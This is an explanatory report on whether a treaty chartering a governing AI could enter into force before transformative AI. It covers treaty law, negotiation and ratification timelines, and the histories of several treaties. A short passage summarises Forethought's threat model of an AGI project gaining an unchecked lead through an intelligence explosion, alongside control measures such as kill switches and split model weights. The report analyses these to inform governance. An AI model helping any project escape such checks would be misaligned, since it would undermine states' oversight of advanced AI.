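# Can a treaty chartering a governing AI be finished before transformative AI arrives?

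## What has to happen before a treaty binds anyone?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that agree to it. Most of the rules for making treaties are in another treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which also covers treaties that found international organisations such as the United Nations (Article 5). Many of its rules are defaults that apply only where the negotiators have not agreed on something else.

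In a chartering treaty, states would create, or give authority to, an AI system or AI institution with governing powers. No such treaty exists. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a fairly concrete attempt at one, drafted in plain English. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under the draft, nine states would found an organisation to build AGI: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would promise not to train any AI using more than a set amount of computing without the organisation's approval. The draft is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set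 up the first global network of communications satellites.

Under this draft, governments would stay in charge of the AI, voting on when to release it and on limits to its "model spec", the document that sets out how an AI should behave. A treaty that gave authority to the AI itself would go much further, though it would have to pass through the same legal stages. Forethought calls its draft "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), its overview of the notes around the draft, that it does not currently plan to pursue most of this work.

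Other proposed AI treaties have different aims. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agreement that would forbid the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in all areas, without chartering a governing AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium. It also cites a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves binding detail to later agreements.

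### Why the date matters

A treaty chartering a governing AI would have to be in force, with a working institution behind it, before that AI exists, or at least before one company or government controls such an AI, because after that there may be nothing left to charter.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first will have to decide what goals and rules to give it, and that by default the project's own board would make the final decision. If AGI then sped up AI research so much that superintelligence followed quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project could gain such a large technological lead that no army or economy could check it. It might still choose to share power, but other states would depend on that choice. Before that point, they can bargain by threatening war or withholding components that chipmakers need.

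Forethought admits this is speculative, and the argument holds only if progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. If rivals catch up within months, a treaty loses much less by being late. Forethought also considers a private company the least likely world ruler, because its own government can watch it and take control of it. But this doesn't help treaty-makers much, since Forethought expects such a takeover to produce a hasty government project that no other country has joined.

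There is no agreed test for the kind of AI that would make a chartering treaty too late. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually ask about narrower stand-ins, such as AGI. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and a good one gives probabilities for a range of years instead of a single date.

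### From a proposal to an agreed text

Anyone can propose a treaty, but a proposal has no legal standing. Under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. A research group or an AI company that wants one has to find a government willing to take up the idea. Forethought imagines campaigners in the United States pushing their government to open talks. Before the talks, a few other democracies form a bloc to strengthen their bargaining position. The two sides invite other countries to join only after they have reached a deal. Forethought expects a small group to agree faster than a large one.

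Then someone has to convene the talks. For a treaty open to every state, this is often the UN General Assembly, which passes a resolution giving the mandate to negotiate. For the Vienna Convention itself, the Assembly passed a first resolution on 5 December 1966 and a second a year later, and delegates first met in Vienna on 26 March 1968, nearly sixteen months after the first vote. A mandate can fail for lack of votes. It can also pass and achieve little, because the states that matter stay away or because they agreed only to wording too vague to settle anything. The Convention does not require a mandate, so nine governments that wanted a chartering treaty could invite one another to a meeting.

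Delegates negotiate a treaty's text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a country without further papers, and a delegate accredited to a conference can adopt a text there. Other representatives generally need "full powers", a document from their government that authorises them to act (Article 7). The Convention sets no deadline, so talks can go on for as long as governments keep sending people. They can also collapse over a single clause or after an election changes a delegation's instructions. The Forethought draft contains many provisions that governments could dispute. It gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity, on which votes depend, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China will join later. The accompanying proposal would also give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches on the project's data centres,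 half of which would be in the United States.

Talks that succeed end in adoption, the formal act by which negotiators fix the final text. Article 9 has two default rules for this:

- At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority decides on a different rule.
- Otherwise, all the states that took part in drawing up the text have to consent.

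Negotiators can also work by consensus, which means that a text is adopted only if no participating state objects, so one government can hold up all the others. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, explains that the wording is settled once the text is adopted. The negotiators then authenticate the text, for instance by initialling it, to confirm that it is the definitive version.

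The two-thirds rule can get some treaties past a stubborn minority, but it may help very little with a chartering treaty. If nine founding states met at a conference, six could adopt the text even if the United States voted against it. But under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The United States could carry on building AI, and the six states would have a charter for a project without the country that leads the field.

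### From an agreed text to a binding one

Adopting a treaty does not yet oblige any state to carry it out. Only the procedural clauses apply at once, such as those on how states join and when the treaty takes effect (Article 24).

States then sign the treaty, sometimes after a wait. The General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents on 15 December 2025, and the United Nations announced that the convention would open for signature in Accra in the second half of 2026, on a date still to be fixed.

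A signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states want it to (Article 12). According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), treaties among many states rarely work this way. They usually provide for signature "subject to ratification". Such a signature expresses a state's willingness "to continue the treaty-making process", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A government can decline to sign, or miss the deadline for signing.

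In the meantime, Article 18 requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that signed a treaty for a single joint AGI project and then raced to finish its own would arguably be in breach. This is a weak restraint on a government that thinks it is about to win, because the government can end the duty by announcing that it no longer intends to join.

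Most treaties gain their parties through ratification, a word that covers two acts. At home, a government may need approval from its parliament and new laws to carry out the treaty. Internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document of ratification, and the state hands it to the depositary, the country or organisation that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The *Treaty Handbook* warns against confusing the two, because a state that has approved the treaty at home is still not bound until it delivers the document. States that never signed can often join in one step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

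A legislature can block ratification, and so can a government that never submits the treaty to it. States generally have no deadline to ratify. A state may also try to ratify with a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes a clause's effect for that state. If the treaty founds an organisation, Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation, unless the treaty says otherwise. A state that wants special terms in a chartering treaty may therefore need approval from a body that does not exist yet.

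A treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force. Negotiators write the condition for this, called the entry-into-force threshold, into the text. If they leave it out, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every negotiating state to consent before the treaty takes effect. Modern treaties set their own thresholds, and the *Treaty Handbook* gives very different examples. The 1967 refugee protocol required six states to join. The statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty, followed by a delay of roughly two months. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by every state on a fixed list, while a 2006 agreement on tropical timber counted the number of governments, producers' votes and consumers' share of world imports.

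If a chartering treaty needs only a small number of ratifications to take effect, it could enter into force among states that have no advanced AI to govern. Requiring ratification by every state that has advanced AI would avoid this, but any one of those states could then delay or block the treaty. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect (Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties), but unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

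### Setting up the institution

Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith (Article 26). If the treaty creates an organisation, the parties still have to appoint its head, agree on a budget, find a site and hire staff. Any of this can stall if members do not pay or cannot agree on a head.

A treaty that was legally in force could not govern much without the organisation and equipment needed to run its AI. The Forethought proposal includes a board of governors, contracts with one or more AI companies, data centres spread across the founding states, and very strong security against theft. If the engineering allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), so that nobody could run the system without agreement from two-thirds of the founders.

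Forethought's draft is only an interim arrangement, with a final one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This lets negotiators leave the hardest questions for later and perhaps get AI's help with them. But they would then have to negotiate again in a world where AGI may already exist, and where the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes.

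### When does the clock start?

Negotiating time runs from the start of formal negotiations to adoption. Ratification time runs from adoption to entry into force, so it includes any wait for the treaty to open for signature. Neither includes the years of campaigning before the talks or the work of building an institution afterwards.

How long a treaty takes can depend a great deal on which start and end dates are used. In an invented example, a group of lawyers publishes the idea for a treaty on mining the Moon in January 2000. The General Assembly votes for talks in January 2003, delegates first meet in January 2004, and they adopt a text in January 2007. The treaty enters into force in January 2011, and the Moon-mining authority opens in January 2013.

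| Counting from | Counting to | "How long did it take?" |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting of delegates | Adoption | 3 years (negotiating time) |
| Adoption | Entry into force | 4 years (ratification time) |
| First meeting of delegates | Entry into force | 7 years |
| General Assembly vote | Entry into force | 8 years |
| Publication of the idea | Working institution | 13 years |

All five answers are correct, so someone could cite three years to show that treaties can be quick, or thirteen to argue that they are hopeless. The thirteen-year count is the closest match for a chartering treaty that is still only a proposal, because AI development will continue during the stages that the shorter counts leave out.

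The Vienna Convention's conference, for example, opened on 26 March 1968 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, after just under fourteen months of negotiation. The Convention entered into force more than ten and a half years later, on 27 January 1980.

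## How long have major multilateral treaties taken?

Major treaties vary greatly in how long they take and in which stage takes longest. The Paris Agreement on climate change took three and a half years to negotiate and then only eleven months to enter into force, the reverse of the Vienna Convention's pattern.

The table below lists fifteen well-known treaties, from the shortest negotiation to the longest. Negotiating time starts when governments first met to work on the treaty's text. For instance, the conference on the high seas opened on 4 September 2018 and adopted its agreement on 19 June 2023, 4.8 years later. Two of the treaties are still not in force, so the last column gives their wait up to mid-November 2026.

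| Treaty | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Negotiating time (years) | Ratification time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests above ground, in space and under water) | Jul 1963 | Jul 1963 | Oct 1963 | 0.03 (10 days) | 0.2 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Jul 1966 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (landmines) | Feb 1997 | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
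| Arms Trade Treaty (exports of conventional weapons) | Jul 2012 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Montreal Protocol (gases that damage the ozone layer) | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | Mar 1968 | May 1969 | Jan 1980 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Fish Stocks Agreement (fish that cross sea borders) | Apr 1993 | Aug 1995 | Dec 2001 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Rome Statute (International Criminal Court) | Mar 1996 | Jul 1998 | Jul 2002 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
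| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Jan 1966 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | No | 2.6 | 30.2 so far |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Feb 2022 | May 2025 | No | 3.2 | 1.5 so far |
| Paris Agreement | May 2012 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | Sep 2018 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Dec 1973 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
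| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Sep 1992 | Apr 1997 | 12.5 | 4.7 |

### The typical treaty

The median of the fifteen negotiating times is 2.3 years, the time taken by the Rome Statute. The shortest is ten days and the longest is 12.5 years.

Only thirteen of the treaties have a finished ratification time. Their median time is 1.7 years, and the full list is 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.7, 2.6, 4.0, 4.7, 6.4, 10.7 and 12.5 years.

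The thirteen treaties took a median of 4.5 years from the first meeting to entry into force. The quickest took 87 days and the slowest almost 21 years. The overall median is slightly longer than the sum of the two stages' medians, 4.0 years, because a treaty that is quick at one stage can be slow at the other.

These fifteen treaties were chosen for their prominence, so they are not a random sample. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, put the number of existing treaties at over 250,000. A list of famous treaties probably has too many that were unusually fast or slow, and it has very few of the technical agreements that governments conclude with little public attention.

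KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* provides a partial check on the ratification figure. KEI, a non-profit that works mainly on intellectual property, lists how long various agreements took to enter into force once governments had agreed on them. For the 21 that were not primarily about intellectual property, the median was 1.86 years and the mean was 3.42, close to the median of 1.7 and mean of 3.8 for the thirteen treaties here. But both samples were hand-picked, so their similarity is only mildly reassuring.

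A median is also a poor guide to how long any single treaty will take. Days after the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN's treaty section, said it was "difficult to tell" when it would take effect, according to IPS's *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding* (2013). The treaty took effect just under 21 months after its adoption.

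### When did the talks really begin?

The start dates in the table involve some judgement. The table lists the Partial Test Ban Treaty at ten days because the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated its final text at a single meeting in Moscow. But the same governments had opened a conference on ending nuclear tests in October 1958. Counting from then would make the negotiating time 4.7 years and would raise the median for all fifteen treaties only from 2.3 to 2.4 years.

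The Law of the Sea Convention has a similar problem, because a UN committee on the seabed was already supposed to be preparing draft articles in 1971. Counting from then would make the negotiating time about eleven years. The table instead starts with the conference in December 1973, because the committee submitted a report of several volumes but no basic draft, according to Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, twelve months after the sixtieth ratification, which an account on the legal database vLex dates to 16 November 1993. *The Tribunal*, published by ITLOS, the court that the convention set up, also gives 16 November 1994, but Treves gives 14 November.

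Even when a negotiation has a clear start date, its length can mislead about how much work went on. The Law of the Sea conference took 8.4 years from its opening to the adoption of the text, but the session dates in its Final Act (United Nations, 1982) show that it sat for 634 of those roughly 3,070 days, or about a fifth of the time.

### Counting from the first proposal

A chartering treaty is still only a proposal, so the next table shows how long ten of the fifteen treaties took to get from first proposal to agreed text. Each figure is the difference between two calendar years and could be off by up to a year. Rank 1 is the quickest.

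| Treaty | First proposal | Years from proposal to adoption | Rank from start of talks | Rank from first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Nordic governments, 1983 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Campaign groups, 1992 | 5 | 2 | 2 (tie) |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | President of the European Council, 2020 | 5 | 8 | 2 (tie) |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | India's prime minister, 1954 | 9 | 1 | 4 (tie) |
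| Rome Statute | Trinidad and Tobago, 1989 | 9 | 5 | 4 (tie) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, 1958 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Malta, 1967 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | UN International Law Commission, 1949 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Disarmament talks in Geneva, 1968 | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | India's prime minister, 1954 | 42 | 7 | 10 |

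Timing these ten treaties from when the idea appeared, rather than from the start of formal talks, raises the median from about 2.4 years to 9.5. It also changes their order from fastest to slowest. The pandemic agreement moves from eighth to joint second because its formal talks, though fairly long, began little more than a year after the idea appeared. The Vienna Convention drops from fourth to eighth because the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had spent many years on the draft before any conference met.

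A treaty's first proposal is harder to date than its first meeting. The figure for the Rome Statute counts from Trinidad and Tobago's request to the General Assembly in 1989, but the Assembly had already asked for a study of an international criminal court in 1948, and a founder of the Red Cross had suggested one in 1872. Counting from those earlier dates would give 50 years and 126 years.

Official accounts vary in the same way. ITLOS says the Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate, whereas the account on vLex gives fifteen years of "negotiation and drafting", which is correct only if the count starts with Malta's proposal. Testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, dates the first discussions of the Arms Trade Treaty to around 2000 to 2002. About ten years of further work followed before the "intensive negotiations" of 2012 and 2013. The table's figure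 of 0.8 years covers only those intensive negotiations.

### Three recent agreements

The Paris Agreement, the high seas agreement and the pandemic agreement are the most recent of these treaties, and nearly every government took part in all three.

The Paris Agreement took 3.6 years to negotiate, counted from its working group's first meeting, or 8.0 years including an earlier failed attempt. In Bali in December 2007, governments set out to reach a climate agreement by the end of 2009, but they failed to adopt one at Copenhagen. In Durban in December 2011, they set a new deadline of 2015. The working group first met in May 2012, and governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015. It entered into force 328 days later, on 4 November 2016.

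The high seas agreement protects marine life in the parts of the ocean that belong to no country. The General Assembly created a working group on the subject in November 2004, and a preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017. The negotiating conference opened in September 2018, and the pandemic delayed one of its sessions by two years. Delegates adopted the text in June 2023, the sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, and the agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026. It took a little over 21 years from the working group's creation to entry into force, including 4.8 years of formal talks.

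No state can yet sign the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement. Governments began negotiating it in February 2022 and aimed to finish by May 2024. They missed that date and adopted the agreement in May 2025 by putting off one of the hardest parts, an annex on how countries will share dangerous viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them. Countries need the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), which carries a WHO statement.

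In May 2026 the negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex asked for up to another year. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but without a finished annex, according to the French news report *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026). They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

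The 3.2 years in the table is therefore a low figure for the pandemic agreement. If its text is complete only when the annex is, the negotiating time will be at least 5.2 years. After that, the agreement still needs sixty ratifications to take effect. A chartering treaty that left its hardest clauses for later could likewise be adopted before governments can join it.

### Treaties that never made the list

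The first table includes only treaties with an adopted text, because without one there is no total negotiating time to report. This introduces survivorship bias, because the table leaves out talks that are still going and talks that governments abandoned. Talks on a new treaty could end up in either group.

Research on treaty durations can also omit unfinished negotiations. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose measured how long 88 regional trade agreements took from the start of talks to their conclusion. They introduce the subject with the Doha round, global trade talks that had by then gone on for more than a decade "with no end in sight". Data on concluded agreements exclude such talks, however long they last.

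Three unfinished treaties give a sense of what is missing:

- **The fissile material cut-off treaty** would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for such talks in Geneva, agreed on a mandate in March 1995. It set up a committee for a few weeks in 1998 and has never produced a text. By mid-November 2026, 31.6 years had passed since the mandate.
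- **The comprehensive convention on international terrorism** began as an Indian proposal in 1996. UN delegates started work on a draft in September 2000, and 26.1 years later they still have not agreed on one.
- **The plastics treaty** got its mandate from the UN Environment Assembly in March 2022, with the aim of finishing by the end of 2024. Talks opened in November 2022, which makes them 4.0 years old.

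The plastics talks are the only one of these negotiations that may be near an end. The August 2025 session in Geneva failed to produce an agreed text, and the chair later resigned. Delegates met for one day on 7 February 2026 to deal with the vacancy and held no substantive negotiations, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. Heads of delegation then held four days of informal talks in Bangkok at the end of September. Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) puts the next formal negotiations in March 2027, roughly nineteen months after the Geneva session.

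CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that the new chair thinks a deal is possible then. If delegates reach one by then, the treaty will have taken about 4.3 years to negotiate, compared with the two years governments had planned. As with the sea conference, delegates have spent most of this time apart, with only about six weeks of substantive formal sessions so far.

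### How much the unfinished treaties change the figures

For the three unfinished treaties, the time elapsed so far is a minimum. The next table adds them to the fifteen. Its last two rows also count the two treaties that governments have adopted but that are still not in force.

| Measure | Finished cases only | Unfinished cases included |
|---|---|---|
| Median negotiating time | 2.3 years (15 treaties) | 2.5 years (18) |
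| Mean negotiating time | 3.1 years (15) | At least 6.0 years (18) |
| Text agreed within four years | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Median ratification time | 1.7 years (13) | Probably 2.6 years (15) |
| Median from first meeting to entry into force | 4.5 years (13) | About 6 to 8 years (18) |

Including the three unfinished negotiations nearly doubles the mean negotiating time but barely changes the median, since three more slow cases shift the middle of the list by only a place or two. The fifteen finished negotiations took 45.8 years in total, for a mean of 3.1 years. The three unfinished ones add 31.6, 26.1 and 4.0 years, which brings the total to 107.5 years and the mean to 6.0. Each further year in which none of the three finishes adds another two months to the mean. If one of them never finishes, the mean has no final value, so the share of talks that finish by a given date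 is more useful.

The last two rows are less exact because the pandemic and plastics treaties could still turn out fairly quick or very slow. The ratification figure will be 2.6 years unless the pandemic agreement enters into force before mid-December 2027. The bottom row ranges from six to eight years, depending on how soon both treaties take effect.

Negotiations that are already delayed also seem likely to be delayed further. Six of the eighteen had no text after four years, counting the plastics talks, which reach four years in late November 2026. Three eventually produced a text, after 4.8, 8.4 and 12.5 years. Two others have gone more than 25 years without one.

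Neither the fifteen finished treaties nor the three unfinished ones are a random sample. The unfinished ones are well known partly because they stalled, and choosing a different three would change the figures. The right sample would be every treaty that governments ever began to negotiate, with its outcome, but abandoned talks are easy to lose track of.

Better counts exist for treaties that reached a text. According to the Union of International Associations' *Limited acceptance of international treaties*, the UN Secretary-General was the depositary for 179 multilateral treaties in June 1968, and 41 of them (23 per cent) had not entered into force. Of 53 treaties among the countries of the Americas, 10 (19 per cent) were not in force by July 1984. Some of the treaties not in force were probably just recent and took effect later. Neither count includes talks that never reached a text.

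The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took 2.6 years to negotiate, which is quite ordinary, but it has gone longer without entering into force than any other treaty in the first table. Its negotiators in Geneva ended their work in August 1996 without the unanimity their rules required, and the General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September. The treaty was still not in force when Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) marked the anniversary of that vote.

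## Why did the treaties on the sea, chemical weapons and the criminal court take so long?

The Law of the Sea Convention took 27 years to get from first proposal to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 29. The Rome Statute took 13 years counted from 1989, or 54 counted from 1948. The Law of the Sea was slow because negotiators had to settle almost every use of the oceans in one agreement. The chemical weapons talks stalled because the Cold War rivals would not accept inspections from each other. Governments set aside the criminal court for most of four decades, then agreed on one fairly quickly, partly because they were willing to decide by vote.

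### A single bargain for the whole ocean

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to put the deep seabed under international control. Companies had begun prospecting there for manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo wanted governments to treat these minerals as the common heritage of mankind.

This proposal was fairly narrow, and so was the alternative. Earlier in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had suggested a conference on straits, overflight, fishing and the width of coastal waters, according to a United Nations history of the convention (1998). But in 1970 the General Assembly decided that the ocean's problems were too closely connected to handle separately, and called a conference on all of them.

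Treves traces this decision partly to decolonisation. The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, and most of the new ones had not joined the 1958 conventions on the sea. They distrusted rules that the maritime powers had largely shaped. A wide agenda gave these states a reason to take part, but it also let a quarrel over one subject hold up all the others. The conference opened in December 1973, six years after the speech.

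The conference then began without a draft treaty. In 1958 delegates had worked from articles prepared by the International Law Commission, but this time 160 states had only a mass of competing proposals. They had no single text to amend until 1975, when the chairmen of the three main committees each wrote part of one on their own responsibility.

The conference's voting rules also slowed it. Under a "gentleman's agreement", delegates would not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Even declaring those efforts exhausted took a two-thirds majority of the states voting, including more than half of the states at the session. An anniversary article from the United Nations (2014) explains that governments did not expect rules imposed by a simple majority to last. They also remembered that conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to agree on how wide a country's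 territorial sea could be.

The conference decided by consensus and treated the treaty as a "package deal", in which nothing was agreed until everything was. The dispute over straits shows how this worked. When the conference opened, 25 states claimed a territorial sea of three nautical miles, 66 claimed twelve, and eight claimed 200. A twelve-mile limit would have put more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar and Hormuz, under the control of coastal states. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on free passage for their warships and aircraft. Coastal states offered only "innocent passage", which would have required submarines to surface and given aircraft no right to fly over.

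Coastal states got twelve-mile territorial seas and control of fish, oil and minerals out to 200 miles, and the naval powers got a new right of "transit passage" through straits. Neither side would have had much reason to make its concessions without the other's. But a government that expects to trade one claim for another has to leave both unsettled until the end, so early agreement on any single issue was worth little. Treves describes the procedure as "at the same time necessary and lengthy".

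Delegates found ways to speed up the negotiations. They moved the hardest bargaining into small groups, and in 1977 the conference's officers merged the separate drafts into one. After that, the officers would change the text only if a revision had widespread support. Seven new groups took on the remaining issues. Even so, the conference needed nearly five more years, over half its total length, to get from the merged draft to a vote.

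### The mining rules

The hardest dispute to settle was over who would mine the seabed. Industrial countries wanted an international authority that would license private companies. Developing countries wanted an international public company to do the mining for everyone's benefit. Negotiators settled on a "parallel system" in which both private companies and the international company could mine.

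A change of government in Washington ended this compromise. In March 1981, days before a session at which many delegates hoped to finish, the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole draft. It later demanded changes to the mining rules, and developing countries would not accept them. In April 1982 the conference declared that efforts to reach consensus had been exhausted and voted down the last amendments. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the treaty and voted against it, but the treaty passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions.

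The dispute continued after the vote ended the conference. According to the United Nations anniversary article, 117 states signed on the first day, but most industrial countries would not ratify. The 1982 rules capped mineral production, could require companies to sell their technology to the international enterprise, and let three-quarters of the members later change the mining system for everyone.

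In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks on these objections, and governments met fifteen times over four years. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that dropped the production cap and the forced sale of technology. The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the mining authority's council if it joined. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994.

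The change brought in most of the industrial states that had stayed out. The United Nations' *UNCLOS at 30* counts 41 states that joined in the 1980s and 90 in the 1990s. The United States still has not joined, although its government sent the convention to the Senate in 1994.

The dispute over seabed mining concerned an industry that did not yet exist. In the 1970s many people thought commercial mining was about to start, but by the late 1990s the United Nations history reported that some experts did not expect it until well after 2000. Fading hopes of profit probably made the 1994 compromise easier. A treaty chartering a governing AI would also set up an authority over something nobody has built yet, but the stakes would probably rise during the negotiations, making a late compromise harder.

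### Chemical weapons and the problem of inspection

Governments have tried to ban poison weapons for centuries. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's chemical weapons authority, starts with a 1675 Franco-German agreement on poison bullets. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it let countries keep making and storing them. Disarmament negotiators in Geneva began discussing a fuller ban in 1968.

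Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, thinks the early negotiators probably wanted little more than a stronger version of the 1925 protocol. He writes that the talks became a career for many of them.

At first the Geneva talks covered biological weapons too. Governments split the two subjects because they were willing to ban biological weapons without inspections. They agreed the text of the Biological Weapons Convention by December 1971, less than two and a half years after Britain submitted a draft. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Omitting inspections had saved years of negotiation, but it left other countries no good way to detect the breach.

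Chemical weapons seemed too useful to armies for states to ban them on trust alone. Moss found that verification was an overriding concern for most delegations in disarmament talks, and that Cold War mistrust constantly hampered the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated privately in the late 1970s without reaching a deal. In March 1980 the Geneva disarmament conference, which had about forty members and worked by consensus, set up a working group. At first the group was only allowed to identify the issues a treaty would have to cover, and it did not get a mandate for full negotiations until 1984.

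In April of that year US Vice-President George H. W. Bush presented a complete American draft. It would have let members demand an inspection of suspicious government sites at very short notice, and the inspected country could not refuse. Soviet officials called this a licence to spy. They also complained that it was lopsided, because nearly all Soviet industry belonged to the state while American chemical companies were private.

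This dispute was hard to settle because both sides had legitimate concerns. If inspectors visit only the sites a country declares, the country can hide weapons elsewhere. But a country with no chemical weapons may still have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of a military base that holds other secrets. A treaty on AI would face a similar problem if inspectors had to look inside data centres that also hold military work or valuable company secrets.

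The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, and in August 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory inspections on demand. Western governments had proposed these inspections, but now they had to consider being inspected themselves, and some had doubts. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a weaker version that gave the inspected country more time and more control over what inspectors could see.

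Other obstacles disappeared as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. The next year, coalition troops fought a war against Iraq in which they feared gas attacks. After the war Bush, by then president, dropped the American demand to keep a small stockpile until every country capable of making the weapons had joined. Australia circulated a full compromise draft in March 1992, and the Geneva conference agreed on a final text that September.

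Moss credits the outcome mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, rather than to the nearly universal wish for compromise. This seems to explain the deadlock but not the whole delay, because the talks lasted another five years after Shevardnadze's concession. Negotiators spent some of that time on technical and institutional questions. A 1992 United Nations conference paper on the draft has separate sections on abandoned weapons, the chemical industry, the membership of the executive council and the new organisation's finances.

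Under the final rules, a country cannot refuse an inspection on demand. The executive council can stop a request within twelve hours, but only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected country can cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive at its border. Governments had spent years arguing about these inspections, but no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating.

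The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

### A criminal court after forty years of standstill

In 1937 governments adopted a convention to create an international criminal court, but no state ratified it. The UN General Assembly asked for a new study in 1948, and a UN committee produced a draft statute in 1951, but the project then stalled until the end of the Cold War.

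Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the main committee at the Rome conference, and his colleague Oosterveld give three reasons for the standstill over the criminal court in their lecture *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century*. Most people assumed that the court would try the crime of aggression, but the major powers could not agree on how to define it. Those powers also distrusted each other too much to give up any control to a new institution. Many wars of the period were in effect contests between the superpowers, so a trial over crimes in one of them would have looked like a trial of the sponsoring superpower.

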